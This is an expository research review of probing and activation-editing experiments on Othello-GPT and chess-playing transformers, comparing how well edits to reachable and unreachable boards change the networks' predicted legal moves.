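A successful edit to an unreachable board justifies the claim that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model in nearly these terms. In their definition, a simple function, such as a linear probe, must recover the state of the world from the network's activations. For the model to be causal, the relevant part of the output must also depend on the recovered state. In Othello this means that for activations z,

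predicted legal moves(z) = L(probe(z)).

They recommend checking such an equation beyond the activations that real inputs produce, and a board edit does this.

They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. One is that the network must have learned the model, so an equally simple function must not be able to read the state straight from the input. Othello only partly meets this condition. Li and colleagues note that a linear function of the moves can tell whether a square is occupied, since the list of moves names every square that a player has filled. The discs' colours are harder to work out, so changing a disc's colour is a better test than filling or emptying a square. But no change of colour can produce Kenneth Li's example of an unreachable board, which has two disconnected blocks of discs.

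Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow for approximate matches, which lets them include networks that mix a world model with other heuristics. They cite Othello-GPT as a likely example. They would rather drop the word "understands", because they think asking whether a network understands its input mostly leads to misunderstandings.

Other researchers do use the word "understanding", but they disagree about what it requires. Beckmann and Queloz define it as grasping how things are connected, and distinguish several levels. One level, "state-of-the-world understanding", involves tracking changes in the world, and a network that keeps an Othello board up to date seems to fit. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also uses Othello-GPT as a worked example of a system that learns a hidden model of a game it has never been shown.

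Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that tracking states is not enough for human-level understanding. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment of a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, a certain domino never falls. Someone who tracked every domino could say that it stayed up because none of its neighbours fell, and could trace the causes back as far as they liked, but would never reach the real explanation, which is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi accept that a world model could include "641 is prime" as a state, but they object that such a flexible framework would explain less and be harder to refute. They don't claim that AI models are incapable of understanding.

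Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, has a more specific worry, which applies however rich the network's representation is. Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both answer every question about the map correctly. They then receive complete reports about a different set of connections between the places. One system draws a new map, while the other can only keep using the old one. No number of questions about the original map would have revealed this difference.

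Wu applies this to a claim by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who cited the Othello work in 2023 as support for the conclusion that language models build world models and therefore understand the world to some extent. Wu accepts the claim if "understanding" means that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, and counts the edits to unreachable boards as part of the evidence. But the edits are not evidence that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples, choose informative moves to try, or remember what it had learned.

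Wu also holds that evidence of a working mechanism can justify credit for untested cases, within the range where there is reason to expect the mechanism to work. For Othello-GPT, that range depends on which mechanism it has. A general outflanking rule would cover every board, whereas a collection of line rules would cover only the boards whose lines it includes.

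## How a board is written into a model's activations

To make Othello-GPT act on a different board, researchers have to know how its activations encode each disc. They find this out by using a probe to read the board from the activations. They then either use the probe to push the activations towards a new board, or train another small network to turn a board directly into activations.

### Reading the squares

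A probe for one square takes the residual stream at the latest move, a vector x of 512 numbers, and gives a probability for each of the square's three possible states. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p(x) = softmax(Wx).

W holds 512 weights for each state, so Wx is three scores, each a weighted sum of the activations. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A linear probe can only read a state that shifts the activations in a consistent direction. A two-layer probe can also pick up combinations of features, because it has a hidden layer in the middle:

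p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. Their linear probes had an error of at least 20.4%, compared with 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network, so training seemed to have added little. Two-layer probes did far better, with an error of 1.7% after the network's seventh layer. They apparently relied on what the network had learned rather than computing the board themselves, because on the untrained network their errors were above 25%, hardly better than those of the linear probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

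That conclusion depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) took the same trained network and labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same pattern in a network of the same size they had trained themselves.

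| After layer | Linear probe, black/white/empty: error (Li and colleagues) | Two-layer probe, black/white/empty: error (Li and colleagues) | Linear probe, mine/yours/empty: error (Hazineh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9% | 11.3% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 20.6% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 21.1% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 21.6% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 22.2% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
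| 8 | 23.1% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

### Why "mine" and "yours" work better than "black" and "white"

Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn. The rule for a legal move is the same for both if each disc is labelled as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. A network that stores the board this way can use one set of line rules, but it would need a separate set for each player if it stored colours.

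Suppose the activations shift in a direction v when D5 holds a disc of the player to move, and in the opposite direction, −v, when it holds an opponent's disc. A black disc on D5 then produces v on Black's turn and −v on White's, and a white disc does the reverse. Over a whole game, each colour produces both v and −v, so a linear probe can't separate black discs from white ones.

The same point can be put in symbols. Let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. With black as 1 and white as −1,

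colour = m × t.

No weighted sum of m and t has the right sign in all four cases, but a hidden layer can compute their product. The two-layer probes probably did this by reading whose disc it was and whose turn it was, then combining the two. In that case, the nonlinear step was in the probe, and the network's own representation was linear.

A linear black/white/empty probe can still tell whether a square is empty. If the best one got every empty square right, its 20.4% error would mean that it misjudged about 39% of the discs, compared with 50% for guessing between black and white at random. Nanda and colleagues could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention step, which copies information from earlier places in the list.

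The attention steps also separate the moves by player. Each step has several heads, which can look at different places in the list. Nanda and colleagues found heads that look only at every other move, and therefore only at one player's moves. In the third layer of their network, Hazineh and colleagues found that attention was split almost exactly in half between heads that look at the moves of the player whose turn it is and heads that look at the opponent's.

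*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls this view of the board "egocentric" and swaps the labels between odd and even moves. Applied literally, this rule gives the wrong labels after a pass, so it is safer to base the labels on whose turn it actually is.

The labels matter for editing the activations as well as reading them. After the opening C5, it is White's turn and D5 holds a black disc, which counts as "yours". To turn it white, a researcher has to push the activations towards "mine". On Black's turn, turning a black disc white would mean pushing towards "yours" instead, so a fixed "white" direction would be wrong about half the time.

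### How much of the board can be read without the flips

A probe can score well even if the network has not worked out any flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6*, measured this by training classifiers on simple summaries of the move list. The richest summary recorded whether each square had been played, by which player and how many moves ago, which amounts to the board as if discs never changed colour. Classifiers trained on it got 80% of squares right with black/white/empty labels and 81% with mine/yours/empty, compared with 46% for a constant guess.

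Garg calls such a score the floor. The moves determine the board completely, so the best possible accuracy is 100%, and the useful measure is how much of the gap a probe closes:

share of the gap = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

On the published Othello-GPT, Garg's linear probe for mine/yours/empty reached 98.6% accuracy and closed 92% of the gap. The linear probe for black/white/empty reached only 74.5%, which is below the floor, so it gave no evidence that the network had computed any flips. Adding the network's activations to a linear probe that already had the summary of the moves raised accuracy by 18 percentage points with mine/yours/empty labels, but did not help with black/white/empty.

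Garg's two-layer probe for black/white/empty reached 89.2% accuracy, which closed 45% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. This probably understates what the activations contain, because Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original work used. The 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported would close about nine tenths of the gap if measured from the same floor. A summary that guessed at flips using rules of thumb would raise the floor and lower all these shares.

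Brodjian and colleagues compared probes in a similar way. Their measure, Probe Skill, is the proportion of errors a probe avoids relative to always guessing each square's most common state. A linear probe given the list of moves scored 0.79, and a two-layer probe scored 0.81. A linear probe on the trained network's activations scored 0.975. Two-layer probes of this size therefore can't compute much of the flipping from the moves, so the network must be computing the rest.

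This matters for editing because most edits recolour a disc. If a probe decoded only who had placed each disc, pushing the activations along its directions would change the network's record of who played where and might not change the current colours.

An edit could also fail because the network keeps a second copy of the board that the probe doesn't read. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested for this at one layer, where a linear probe was 99.4% accurate. The experiment removed the probe's directions for each square from the activations and then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than picking one of the three states at random. So those activations held no spare linear copy, but the experiment doesn't rule out a nonlinear copy, or traces of the board elsewhere in the network.

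### Changing the activations step by step

The original editing method uses the probe in reverse. In training, the researcher keeps the activations fixed and adjusts the probe's weights to lower its loss. For an edit, the probe stays fixed and the activations change:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

B′ is the target board, and L here is the probe's loss on that board. The derivative shows how each of the 512 numbers affects the loss, and α sets the size of the step. After enough steps, the probe's output matches the target board.

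Li and colleagues applied this as follows:

1. Run the network on a partial game up to a chosen layer.
2. At the latest move only, take gradient steps until the probe reads the new state on the chosen square.
3. Run the next layer on the edited vector.
4. Repeat the gradient steps on the result, and continue in this way to the last layer.
5. Read off the predicted moves.

All 64 squares share the same 512 numbers, so changing one square may affect others. Li and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the other squares but found no clear benefit. Brodjian and colleagues included such a penalty in their version, which took 100 steps at each layer.

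The repetition in step 4 is necessary because the network tends to undo the edit. In one case, Li and colleagues changed C4 to black after the fifth layer, and the probe read a black disc there, but after the sixth layer it read the original disc again. When they repeated the edit at later layers, C4 stayed black.

The original disc could come from at least two sources. The edit changes only the vector at the latest move, so later layers can still use the vectors at earlier moves, which reflect the real game. The edited vector may also contain traces of the old board, since the gradient steps only have to change the probe's output. Nanda and colleagues similarly suggest that, after their own edits, later layers may use information left over from earlier layers. They also suggest self-repair as a possible explanation. This is a tendency of language models to compensate when someone disrupts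 part of their computation, and other researchers have called it the Hydra effect.

Editing every later layer makes the result somewhat harder to interpret. The last edit comes just before the network turns its activations into move probabilities, so it might change the predictions directly, without any layer using the new board. The probe learned only about discs, so this is less of a concern, but a single edit in the middle of the network would be clearer evidence.

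### Adding a direction

Since the board is linear in the mine/yours coding, no search is needed. Each state of each square has a direction in the residual stream, and Nanda and colleagues simply added it:

x′ = x + αd,

where d is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square.

As a simplified example, suppose d has length 1 and the probe measures D5 by how far x extends along d, with positive values for "mine" and negative for "yours". If the value is −2, adding 4d changes it to 2, so the probe now classifies the disc as "mine". The addition doesn't affect anything the network stores at right angles to d, and it affects other squares only to the extent that their directions overlap with d.

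This edit was about as accurate as the gradient method. It also supports the view that the board is represented linearly, because the directions a probe finds are the ones that change the network's behaviour. Gradient steps are less constrained, and could in principle find an odd combination of numbers that produces the desired probe output. Nanda and colleagues also used the "empty" direction to erase discs, and found a "flipped" direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction also changed the predictions, though less accurately.

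They added the direction at every layer. When they tried fewer, the predictions changed properly only if they edited enough layers.

Brodjian and colleagues managed with one edit at one layer, using a method they call pseudoinverse injection:

z* = z + αW⁺(s* − f(z)).

Here z is the original vector (rescaled so that all its numbers vary by similar amounts), f(z) is the linear probe's output for z, and s* is the target board. To match the target, the output must change by s* − f(z). W⁺, the pseudoinverse of the probe's weights, converts this difference into the smallest change in the activations that would produce the required output. With α = 1, the probe's output equals the target exactly.

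They tried many values of α and every layer, so their success with a single edit may be partly due to tuning. But their conclusions stayed the same when they chose the settings on separate test cases. A single edit is also easier to interpret, because the remaining layers must turn the new board into moves without further edits.

### Replacing the whole vector

Brodjian and colleagues' other method needs no probe. They trained a small network g, which they call an inverse map, to predict the activations from the board:

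z* = g(s*).

The map is about the size of a two-layer probe and works in the opposite direction. Its input marks each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and its output is a full vector of 512 numbers. Its training data consisted of about 1.2 million pairs of boards and activations from ordinary games, and included neither edited boards nor the moves that an edit should produce. To make an edit, the researchers give the map the target board and, at one layer, replace the network's vector at the latest move with the map's output.

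Hazineh and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea in 2023. They trained a linear map to invert their linear probe and used it to turn a chosen board into activations at a single layer.

An inverse map replaces the whole vector, including information that the board doesn't determine. After the fifth layer, where Brodjian and colleagues' map worked best, the board accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations. The edit loses the rest, so it can work only if the later layers don't depend much on it.

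The map was trained on 1.2 million examples, so it might have memorised the activations for many boards and returned those of the closest one. Brodjian and colleagues checked this with a nearest-neighbour control. For each target board, they found the ten training boards that differed from it on the fewest squares, averaged the network's activations for those ten, and wrote the average into the network. In Othello, these edits never succeeded at any layer, and on average they made the network's predictions worse than they were with no edit.

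The control is also evidence about how edits work for unreachable boards. All the training boards came from real games, so the ten neighbours of an unreachable board are all reachable. If an edit worked by retrieving the activations of similar reachable boards, the control should have worked too. Its failure suggests that the inverse map has learned how individual squares contribute to the activations and can combine those contributions in new ways. The control probably failed because the neighbours often have the wrong disc on the squares that matter, and averaging blurs those squares further.

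### Edits that come too early or too late

The choice of layer makes a large difference. Brodjian and colleagues measured it with two scores. The first covers only the squares whose legality the edit changes:

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new),

where d_old and d_new are the distances from the edited network's predictions to the correct ones for the old and new boards. It is −1 if the predictions match the old board and 1 if they match the new one. The second covers all the squares:

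Edit Fidelity = 1 − (error after the edit) / (error without the edit),

with both errors measured against the new board. It is 1 for a perfect result and negative if the edit makes the predictions worse. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if the index is at least 0.4 and the fidelity at least 0.25.

They number the places where they can edit the residual stream from 0, before the first layer, to 8, after the last.

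| Residual point | Probe Skill (two-layer probe) | Edit Index (inverse map) | Edit Fidelity (inverse map) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.346 | −0.23 | −1.07 |
| 1 | 0.810 | −0.20 | −0.99 |
| 2 | 0.879 | −0.03 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.952 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.966 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.974 | 0.39 | −0.21 |
| 7 | 0.975 | 0.22 | −1.03 |
| 8 | 0.976 | 0.16 | −2.08 |

The inverse map succeeds only at points 4 and 5, although the probe decodes the board more accurately at every later point. Pseudoinverse injection also works best around those points and fails from point 6 on. The gradient method, which repeats the edit at every later layer, works only if it starts before point 6.

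Early edits fail because the network hasn't finished computing the board. At point 3, for instance, the next layers are still collecting information from earlier moves that contradicts the edit. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by preventing the last layers from attending to earlier moves. The network's loss is normally 2.029 per move. It rose by 0.013 when they restricted the last two layers and by 0.076 when they restricted the last three, but by more than 0.258 when the restriction began at the fifth layer or earlier. By point 5, the vector at the latest move contains nearly everything the network needs, which probably helps a single edit there survive.

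Late edits seem to fail for different reasons depending on the method. By point 6 the network has started to work out the legal moves. If an edit changes only the board directions, the moves already computed for the old board remain, and too few layers are left to replace them. Li and colleagues explain the failure of their own late edits this way. An inverse map erases the partly computed moves, along with other details that the later layers had added. In another test, Brodjian and colleagues used the map to write back the board that was already there, which ideally would change nothing. This did little harm at points 4 and 5 but raised the error substantially everywhere else.

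Chawla and colleagues found a similar limit with a different kind of edit. They rotated the residual stream from the form their network uses for ordinary Othello into the form it uses for a variant called Iago. The rotation worked well when applied after any of the first seven layers. When applied after the eighth, it worked for the first prediction but got worse as the game went on. They explain that an edit this late can only relabel the output, because the network has already done its calculation for ordinary Othello. Early rotations may succeed where early board edits fail because they convert the whole representation, which leaves less contradictory information for later layers to collect.

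### Boards that a probe can read but an edit can't use

High probe accuracy in the late layers can be misleading. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a linear probe was about 99.4% accurate after each of the last three layers. Hazineh and colleagues got 99.5% after the last two, but editing the activations there had no effect on the model's predictions.

They tested edits by choosing two legal moves in the same position. They gave the network a game ending in one of them, edited its activations to represent the board the other would have produced, and checked whether the predictions came to resemble those for the other move. All the boards in this test were therefore reachable. The edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Brodjian and colleagues, who used a different network and different scores, found slightly different limits, but both studies found that edits work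 in the middle of the network and fail near its end.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. Even one with a single layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of larger ones, but edits did not change the predictions the way they did in the larger networks. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow networks contain the board but don't use it to choose moves.

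The evidence for that conclusion is limited. In a one-layer network, any edit after the first layer is also an edit after the last, so it can affect only the output step, and edits at that stage fail in deep networks too. The single layer might still use a board internally, between its attention step and the rest of its calculation. Testing this would require an edit at that point.

Late in the game, it is less clear that the network works out the board before it works out the legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found that the network's top predictions were all legal at an earlier layer than the one where their probe first read the whole board correctly. As the board fills up, simpler clues may be enough to predict legal moves, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs. Edits at every layer still worked at this stage, so the network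 was still using the board. Hazineh and colleagues found that their single-layer edits became less effective, and they suggest that the network may rely on surface statistics there.

Even a successful edit may last for only one prediction, because a transformer reads the original list again at the next move. Brodjian and colleagues showed this in a model that predicts views of two moving discs. After they moved one disc, the Edit Index was 0.61 for the next view but −0.63 one step later. They made the change last by also rewriting the earlier views to agree with it. A researcher can't do the same with legal moves for an unreachable Othello board, because no legal history leads to that board.

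## What models do after the edit, on reachable and unreachable boards

Because an edit lasts for only one prediction, researchers judge it by the very next move.

### The original benchmark

Li and colleagues made 1,000 single-square edits to boards they describe as reachable and 1,000 to boards they describe as unreachable. Each wrong move adds 2 to their top-N error, so half the average error is the average number of wrong moves per board.

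| Target boards | Error after the edit | Null baseline | Wrong moves per 100 boards after the edit | Wrong moves per 100 boards with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 0.12 | 2.68 | 6 | 134 |
| Unreachable | 0.06 | 2.59 | 3 | 130 |

The edits removed about 96% of the error on reachable boards and 98% on unreachable ones. There were three wrong moves per 100 unreachable boards, so at least 97 of every 100 had no wrong moves.

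These are the scores for the best starting layer. On the reachable set, Li and colleagues also tried ten weights for the penalty on disturbing other squares, and the average error ranged from 0.19 to 0.77. Even the highest of these errors is far below the null baseline, so the result doesn't depend on one particular weight.

The task was narrow, however, because an edit changed the legality of only about two squares on average. The low errors are good evidence that the network uses the edited square, but the benchmark provides little evidence about boards that differ from a real game in many places.

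The error comes to about 30 wrong moves over 1,000 unreachable boards, compared with about 60 over 1,000 reachable ones. The difference is probably more than chance, but it doesn't show that unreachable boards are easier, because Li and colleagues did not match the two sets. The boards may differ in how far the game had gone, which squares changed, or what they changed to.

### Recoloured discs, erased discs and larger changes

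The error seems to depend on the kind of edit. Nanda and colleagues ran 1,000 cases on the same trained network, adding a probe's direction at every layer. The network averaged 0.10 errors per board when they flipped a disc's colour, against a null baseline of 2.72, and 0.02 when they erased a disc, against 2.73.

If the original unreachable set contained many erased discs, that could explain its lower error. Nanda and colleagues write that the original experiment only flipped colours, which would rule this out. But Li and colleagues describe each case as a square and a target state, which would allow erasures too.

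Nanda and colleagues don't state which of the two original sets their cases match. They also ran the gradient method on colour flips and got an error of 0.12, the same as the original score on reachable boards. However, their null baseline differs from both original baselines. Their scores therefore confirm that edits work but don't show whether reachability makes a difference.

Many of the erased-disc boards are probably unreachable, though nobody reports checking. Erasing a disc leaves one fewer disc but the same player to move, and a legal game could reach that position only with a different number of passes.

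Two further tests gave weaker or less varied evidence. The first edited boards after move 30, when simpler clues may be enough to find legal moves. The error after colour flips and erasures was still only 0.112, against a null baseline of 1.988. In the second, Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the network's "flipped" direction for it. The error fell from 1.686 to 0.486, or about 24 wrong moves per 100 boards.

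Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, tried larger changes on a separately trained network. In one example, a single edit recoloured two discs, and the network then gave almost no probability to illegal moves. Baldwin also put discs on empty squares, with nearly ideal results. This is an unusual edit because, in training, a square outside the centre was always empty unless it appeared in the list of moves. These results are examples, without an error rate over many boards.

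Baldwin tested whole-board changes more systematically, in about 28,000 cases. Each edit replaced the network's vector with one computed from the board of a different game. After the fourth or fifth layer, the edits worked well enough for the network to separate legal moves from illegal ones, though it spread its probability less evenly than usual. All these boards came from real games, so the results show that the network can handle a large change, but not that it can handle an unreachable board.

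A wrong prediction after an edit can be the fault of the edit rather than the network, as one of Baldwin's failures shows. Recolouring the disc on A1 should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so the edit had also recoloured B2. The network's prediction was correct for the board that its activations now encoded. Some of the few errors in the other experiments may have the same cause.

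### The same edits, sorted by reachability

Brodjian and colleagues made a much fairer comparison using 1,000 single-disc flips, which they sorted into reachable and unreachable boards by exhaustive search. They sorted the boards only after making them, so both groups came from the same procedure and the same stage of the game. Each method also used the same layer and edit strength for both groups.

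Their Edit Index runs from −1 (the old board) to +1 (the new one), so a score of 0.8 means the predictions are nine times as far from the old board as from the new one.

The opening C5, with D5 turned back to white, illustrates such a score. The edit makes B5, D3 and F5 legal, and each should get a probability of 20%. C6 becomes illegal and should fall from 33% to zero. If the network gave 18% to each of the three new moves and 3% to C6, the index would be 0.81.

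| Editing method | Edit Index, 441 reachable boards | Edit Index, 555 unreachable boards | Edit Fidelity, reachable | Edit Fidelity, unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | −0.93 | −0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudoinverse injection | +0.79 | +0.84 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Gradient steps | +0.84 | +0.82 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Inverse map | +0.83 | +0.79 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

All three methods work on both reachable and unreachable boards. Pseudoinverse injection does slightly better on unreachable boards, and the other two methods do slightly worse. Edit Fidelity, which covers the whole prediction, is nearly the same in both groups, so the edits don't damage the rest of the prediction more on unreachable boards than on reachable ones.

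When Brodjian and colleagues retrained the network from different random starting values, the overall Edit Index for pseudoinverse injection had a standard deviation of only 0.015. The method's gap of 0.05 between reachable and unreachable boards may be more than noise, but a network relying on legal move lists would produce a gap in the opposite direction.

Flipping one disc changes the number of discs of each colour, which might make the edited boards unusual in a way unrelated to reachability. Brodjian and colleagues' two-disc edits avoid this because they keep the colour counts the same.

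| Editing method | Edit Index, two discs, reachable | Edit Index, two discs, unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse injection | +0.74 | +0.72 |
| Gradient steps | +0.78 | +0.76 |
| Inverse map | +0.78 | +0.76 |

Here every method scores 0.02 lower on unreachable boards. That gap is about the size of the largest standard error, and the three methods' agreement isn't independent evidence, because they share the same test boards. Any real disadvantage is very small. Two-disc edits also score a little lower than single flips on average, on both kinds of board, perhaps because there is more to get right.

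### Why nearly equal scores are informative

If edits worked by swapping one legal move list for another, they should do better on reachable boards than on unreachable ones. Researchers can therefore use the size of any gap to estimate how much the network might still depend on such lists.

Suppose that some of the successful edits on reachable boards depended on a legal game, and that the corresponding edits on unreachable boards had no effect, leaving the Edit Index at −0.93. The inverse map has the largest shortfall on unreachable boards with a single flipped disc, at 0.04. A complete failure would lower the index by 1.76, from +0.83 to −0.93, so a shortfall of 0.04 would mean that only about 2% of the edits depended on a legal game. If failed edits instead left the predictions halfway between the two boards, the figure would be about 5%. Pseudoinverse injection has no shortfall.

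This rough calculation assumes that the two groups of boards are otherwise equally difficult. If unreachable boards are easier in some other way, that could hide a real dependence on legal games. The identical scores without an edit make this less likely but don't rule it out.

The measure can also detect a difference between reachable and unreachable boards. In a version of Othello with altered rules, Brodjian and colleagues found that the inverse map did clearly better on reachable boards. The equal scores on ordinary Othello therefore suggest that the network treats an edited board in much the same way whether or not a game could have produced it. A network using either a general outflanking rule or a full set of line rules would do this.

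### Deleting pieces in chess

The successful Othello edits all used networks trained on random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether similar edits work in chess, a more complicated game, on networks trained on games between people. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks learned to predict each game's ordinary chess notation one character at a time.

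Linear probes could read the contents of each square with 99.1% accuracy in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger one. For each of 5,000 test positions, Karvonen then did the following:

1. Find the move the network considers most likely, and the piece it would move.
2. Subtract that piece's direction from the activations, without changing the text of the game.
3. Draw five moves at random according to the edited network's probabilities.
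4. Check whether each move is legal on the board without the piece.

Karvonen explains in the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* why it matters which piece is deleted. Deleting a random piece would leave most moves legal, and the network would probably not have moved that piece. Deleting the piece the network is about to move makes its most likely move illegal, so the network does badly if the edit doesn't change its output.

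| Network | Legal on the edited board, no edit | Legal on the edited board, after the edit | Legal on the original board, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

The edit cut the rate of illegal moves from about 59% to between 8% and 10%. However, a network that merely stopped moving the deleted piece, without treating its square as empty, could achieve most of this improvement, because nearly any move by a different piece remains legal after the deletion.

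The last column provides better evidence. Some moves are legal only if the piece is gone, such as moving a queen onto the square where a pawn stood. Of the larger network's moves, 92.0% were legal on the edited board and 85.4% on the original, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the edited board. For the smaller network, the figure is at least 8.6%. These moves suggest that both networks treated the square as empty at least some of the time.

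The edit itself may cause some of the remaining errors. After Karvonen deleted a pawn from c2, the probe no longer detected it there, but the other white pawns had also become less distinct. Choosing the best edit strength for each move raised the success rate to about 98%, which is an upper limit because it involves trying many strengths and keeping one that gives legal moves. As in Othello, edits to a single layer worked best in the middle of the network. In the 8-layer network, the success rate was 7.7% at the first layer, 85.5% at the fifth and 42.5% at the last.

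### Whether the edited chess boards were reachable

Karvonen did not sort the boards by reachability. The published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, skips kings because a legal chess position must have both, but it does not test whether a game could lead to the edited board.

Most of the boards are probably reachable, since captures remove pieces in ordinary chess and players can waste moves to make it the right side's turn. A legal game can even reach the starting position with only White's c2 pawn missing. White moves that pawn to c3 and then c4, then moves the g1 knight to f3 and back twice. Meanwhile, Black's b8 knight goes through c6 and a5, captures the pawn on c4 and returns the same way. After six moves each, every other piece is back where it started and it is White's turn.

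Some deletions produce unreachable boards. For example, deleting a white piece that stands between a white rook and Black's king can leave Black in check on White's turn, which the rules never allow. But nobody has reported how often this happens in the test set, or how well the edits work when it does. The chess results therefore add to the evidence that networks use an encoded board, but they don't test whether this depends on the board being reachable in a legal game.

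A newer study has the same limitation. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games. In nearly 500,000 tests, they deleted the piece the network was about to move. Legal moves on the edited board received 88.8% of the probability on average, compared with 41.0% without the edit.

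In a control test, a random change of the same size left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, while the deletion left it unchanged only 0.05% of the time. So the effect depends on the direction of the edit.

Davis and colleagues also tried adding the network's own activations from six tokens later in the same game, usually three moves on. The later board was reachable, but legal moves on it received only 62.0% of the probability. The method is probably the cause, since adding one full set of activations to another leaves traces of both boards.

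In a separate example, they started from the opening moves e4 and d5 and edited two black pawns at once, returning the d-pawn to d7 and moving the e-pawn to e5. Before the edit, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing on d5 with the e4 pawn. After the edit, the e4 pawn had no legal move and received almost no probability, while 76% went to moving the d2 pawn. The edited board is the position after e4 and e5, one of the most common openings in chess, so the network's training data certainly included it. But players usually answer e5 with a knight move to f3, which suggests that the edit did not just reproduce the network's normal state for that opening.

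## How changes to the game's rules change the result

In ordinary Othello, board edits work about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards, but this does not hold for every game. Brodjian and colleagues trained networks of the same design on ordinary Othello and on three simpler versions of it. All four networks predicted moves almost perfectly, and probes could read the board from each, but the full range of editing methods worked only in the ordinary game.

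### Four games, one kind of network

The simpler versions change the placement rule, the flipping rule or both. Under the new placement rule, a player may use any empty square that touches one of their own discs, along a side or at a corner, even if the move outflanks nothing. Under the new flipping rule, discs never change colour. The adjacent game with flips changes only the placement rule, so a move still flips any discs it outflanks, but it flips only 0.27 discs on average, compared with 2.2 in ordinary Othello.

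Each network was the same size as Othello-GPT and was trained on 18 million games of random legal moves. Because the moves are random, the lowest possible loss is known exactly. The table shows how far each network's loss was above that minimum, how well linear probes read the board from the list of moves and from the activations, and how well each kind of edit worked.

| Game | Loss above the minimum | Probe Skill, moves | Probe Skill, activations | Edit Index, pseudoinverse injection | Edit Index, gradient steps | Edit Index, inverse map |
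|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.018 | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent, flips | 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent, no flips | 0.002 | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Outflanking, no flips | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

With no edit, the Edit Index is between −0.93 and −0.98 in all four games. Poor prediction can't explain the failures, since the network furthest from the minimum loss was the easiest to edit.

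In the adjacent game with flips, only the inverse map, which computes a whole new vector from the target board, met the researchers' standard for success. It scored +0.78 on reachable boards and +0.61 on unreachable ones, so reachability seems to matter somewhat in this game. The score of +0.35 for pseudoinverse injection is unreliable because it varied a lot when Brodjian and colleagues retrained the network from different random starting values.

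The probe scores are weaker evidence in the games without flips, because a linear probe on the list of moves does as well there as a probe on the activations. In the outflanking game without flips, even an untrained network gives a perfect score. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would consider such a board too trivial to count as a learned world model. The main evidence about these two networks is therefore the edits, which failed.

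### Why one changed disc makes the board unreachable

Without flips, every disc keeps the colour of the player who placed it. Each side starts with two discs, so after 20 moves with no passes there are 12 of each colour and Black is to move. Recolouring one disc makes the count 13 to 11. Whenever it is Black's turn in a game without flips,

black discs − white discs = White's passes − Black's passes.

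A different game could therefore produce a 13–11 board after 20 moves only if one player passed at least twice. Players almost never pass that early. In both versions without flips, exhaustive searches found no game that leads to any of the 1,000 edited boards.

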